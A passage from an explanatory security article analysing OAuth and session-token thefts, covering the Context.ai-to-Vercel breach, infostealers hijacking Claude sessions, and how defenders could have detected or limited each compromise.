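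Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped much less. Google sensibly recommends setting session timeouts in Salesforce, but the attacker also had refresh tokens, so how long the exposure lasted depended mainly on how quickly someone responded. Binding the tokens to keys would have helped only if Drift had kept its keys where the attacker couldn't use them.

Customers could also have left fewer working credentials in their records. Google advises victims to search those records for "AKIA", the prefix of long-term AWS key IDs, and to run tools such as TruffleHog that look for credentials in text. If a company ran the same search every month and disabled the keys it found, a theft like this one would still expose its customer records, but the thief couldn't use those keys to get into its cloud accounts.

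### What Context.ai found in March

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose AI agents prepared documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in other applications, so the product held OAuth tokens for those applications.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About February 2026 | Malware called Lumma Stealer infects Context.ai, according to the security company Trend Micro |
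| March 2026 | Context.ai finds and stops an intruder in its AWS environment |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel discloses its own breach; Context.ai announces that the intruder probably took users' tokens |
| 22 April 2026 | Vercel publishes further findings from its investigation |
| 16 October 2026 | Vercel closes the incident |

According to its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike in March, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the AWS environment and the product. The company says it learned only in April that tokens had probably been stolen, based on information from Vercel and further investigation by Context.ai.

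Context.ai detected the intruder but missed the token theft. Shutting down the servers prevented further copying but didn't revoke the tokens already copied, because Google accepts a valid token even if the server that held it no longer exists. Context.ai's statement describes the shutdown in some detail but doesn't mention revoking any tokens.

Context.ai could probably have cut off the stolen Google tokens by disabling its OAuth client. Doing so would have stopped the product for every customer, but the company was closing the product anyway.

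Disabling the client would have prevented the breach at Vercel only if the attacker first used the token there after March, and neither company has given that date. The theft happened before the shutdown, so the attacker may already have used the token by then. In that case, disabling the client would have closed only that way in.

### From one employee's approval into Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. It wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but at least one employee had signed up for AI Office Suite with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Vercel (2026) and Context.ai together give this sequence:

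1. The attacker copies the employee's OAuth token from Context.ai.
2. The attacker uses it to get into Vercel's Google Workspace and takes over the employee's account there.
3. That account gives access to the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there the attacker reaches one of Vercel's internal environments.
5. The attacker lists and decrypts customers' environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs.

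Neither company has explained step 2 in full. An OAuth token normally lets an application read mail or files but not control the account. However, an attacker who can read the mailbox can collect the sign-in links and reset codes that other services send, which may be how step 3 worked.

Customers had not marked the variables in step 5 as "sensitive". That label describes only how Vercel stores a value, so a variable without it can still do harm if stolen. Unlabeled variables can be turned back into readable text, and Vercel warned that they may include API keys, database passwords and signing keys. Vercel stores sensitive variables so that nobody can read them back, and Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to services, reported no evidence that the attacker had accessed them.

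As in the Drift case, the stolen settings could contain credentials for other companies' systems. Vercel told customers to replace those credentials before deleting a project or account, because the attacker's copy would still work after Vercel's was deleted.

Vercel's first count of affected customers was also too low. It later searched its logs of network requests and environment variable reads, and found a few more accounts that the attacker had compromised. It also found a few accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this incident. Vercel checked its published software packages with GitHub, Microsoft and others, and found no tampering.

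The start of the attack is less certain than the rest. Trend Micro traces it to the Lumma Stealer infection, but Arcade reports that Context.ai had not disclosed by 21 April how the intruder got into AWS. Context.ai writes that the intruder "likely" took the tokens and "appears" to have used one at Vercel, while Vercel states without qualification that the attack started at Context.ai.

### What would have stopped it at Vercel

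Vercel's bulletin begins with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both failures contributed. Context.ai lost the token, but the token would have been far less useful to the attacker if Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications or had limited which permissions an employee could grant alone.

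That approval step would annoy employees, since someone who wants to try a tool for ten minutes may wait days for an answer. A company could reduce the delay by letting employees approve harmless permissions themselves, such as access to their name and e-mail address, and reviewing only applications that request access to mail or files.

Customers who marked their keys as sensitive were better protected, but they had to know the option existed. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults for environment variables, which protect customers who don't set the option themselves.

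Logs of variable reads later helped Vercel find more victims. An alert for one employee's account reading many customers' variables might have revealed the theft while it was happening, though Vercel's bulletin doesn't explain how the company discovered the breach.

The client identifier in the token did help. Context.ai's application had its own identifier at Google, and Vercel published it on 19 April so that other companies could search for it. Vercel estimated that the compromise might affect hundreds of the tool's users in many organizations. An administrator who finds the identifier in a company's records can remove that application's access without disrupting other applications.

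### Stolen Claude sessions

On 4 August 2026 Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in the UK, noticed usage rising on a Claude account that nobody was supposed to be using. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* summarizes what De Swardt told TechCrunch. The next day De Swardt disabled everything connected to the account, but usage still rose from 45% to 55% of the allowance. De Swardt asked Anthropic for a list of itemized usage. Anthropic didn't provide one but agreed that something was wrong.

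Anthropic found that somebody had used a compromised session key, the credential that keeps a user signed in, to create OAuth tokens for its coding agent, Claude Code. Ending only the session might have left those tokens working. Anthropic suspended the account, ended all the account's sessions, cancelled the Claude Code tokens stored on its own servers, and refunded £44.49.

It is unclear how the thief got the session key. *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling, gives Anthropic's explanation to De Swardt in more detail. Anthropic said that an apparently unauthorized outside service had probably used the account to process other people's requests. It could not tell from the evidence whether the session data had been stolen or the account had been connected to an external service.

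De Swardt's business sets up agents for small companies, including agents that move purchase-order data from e-mail into accounting software. These are very similar to the invoice agent, and an account connected to one is worth much more to a thief than the account's usage allowance.

In late August Anthropic e-mailed other users whose sessions had been stolen. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company named five kinds of malware on Windows, including Vidar, Lumma and RedLine, and one on a small number of Macs. All were general-purpose infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords, cookies and other credentials from a computer. Anthropic had no reason to believe that the malware came from Claude or was related to it. One user traced the infection to a pirated game.

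Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorized charges. Removing the payment methods limited the damage if the thief got back in. Malwarebytes explains that a thief could use up the account's allowance and any credits, and trigger further purchases if the user had enabled automatic top-ups. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* describes services that pool stolen credentials and resell access to AI well below the normal price.

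These infections may be fairly common among people who use AI tools. Okta examined files stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found Anthropic sign-in tokens from 404 of them, or about 7%. The files aren't known to be connected with the accounts Anthropic locked, so they don't show how many Claude users lost a session in August.

### Why signing out is not enough

Ending a session cancels the stolen cookie but leaves the malware on the computer, so the theft can repeat:

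1. The user signs in with a password and a second factor, and the website gives the browser a session cookie.
2. The malware copies the cookie. The thief uses it on another machine, where the website treats the thief as already signed in.
3. Anthropic ends the session, and the copied cookie stops working.
4. The user signs in again on the same computer and gets a new cookie.
5. The malware copies that one too.

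Anthropic therefore told users to find and remove the malware first, and then to change the passwords saved in their browsers, turn on two-factor authentication for the e-mail account they use with Claude, and add a payment method again. A user who changes the passwords first may give the new ones to the thief. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's warning in the e-mail that a computer "may have been" infected for some time. The thief could then also have sessions for other services, which Anthropic can't end.

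Device Bound Session Credentials would have helped at step 2, because the thief couldn't have renewed the copied cookie on another machine. But malware that is still running could send requests through the user's own browser.

If developers had to sign in again before Claude Code received a new token, the thief in De Swardt's case could not have turned a session into OAuth tokens. The extra step would slightly inconvenience developers, but they don't need a new token often.

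The most obvious gap was in detection. De Swardt noticed the theft only because the account should have been idle. Someone who uses Claude all day would probably not notice another ten percentage points of usage, and Сизов points out that such theft could continue for months. A list of usage by session and device, with an alert for each new Claude Code token, would give users something to check. A sudden rise isn't always theft, since a faulty agent that repeats the same task can also use up an allowance quickly.

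### Whether an employer can revoke Claude's access to mail

Claude can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Slack through what Anthropic calls connectors. A thief with a stolen Claude session can ask Claude to search the user's connected Gmail without having the Gmail token, because Claude uses the token on behalf of whoever is signed in.

The news site VentureBeat raised this concern at the start of September. Despertar Matinal's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026) reproduces VentureBeat's headline, which refers to "grants no IT admin can revoke", and a summary stating that some hijacked accounts had standing access to corporate Gmail and Drive. That doesn't establish that a thief used the access, and the published parts of Anthropic's e-mail are about drained usage and unauthorized charges, not stolen mail.

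The headline is also too strong. Vijilan, a security vendor, gives a milder version of the same report, saying that administrators can't revoke the grants "on their own" because the grants lie outside the identity provider's normal reset process. Resetting an employee's password may leave the grant in place, but if the mailbox belongs to the company, Google keeps the record of the grant and the company's administrator can block the application. Vercel assumes that Google Workspace administrators can see such grants, since it advises them to look for Context.ai's application in their records.

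An employer can't end a session in an employee's personal Claude account, and may not even know that the account exists. Bold Security found that a personal account can easily, and sometimes accidentally, get access to corporate data through a connector that the company has approved. The approval determines which connectors employees may use, but not which Claude account holds the connection. If an infostealer on a home computer copies the personal account's session, the employer has no sign-in log to check.

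Managed authorization through the company's identity provider, described earlier, partly solves this problem. But Anthropic also lets a company leave individual sign-in on, and Claude then falls back to it whenever managed authorization fails. This keeps employees working when the identity provider has a fault. It could also let an employee reconnect after the company has removed their access through the identity provider. A company that wants central control should therefore turn the fallback off.

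These settings apply only to the company's own Claude organization. To block personal Claude accounts, the company has to set restrictions at the mail service. If every Claude account uses the same client identifier there, the service can't use it to tell personal accounts from company ones, and the administrator may have to allow all of them or block all of them.
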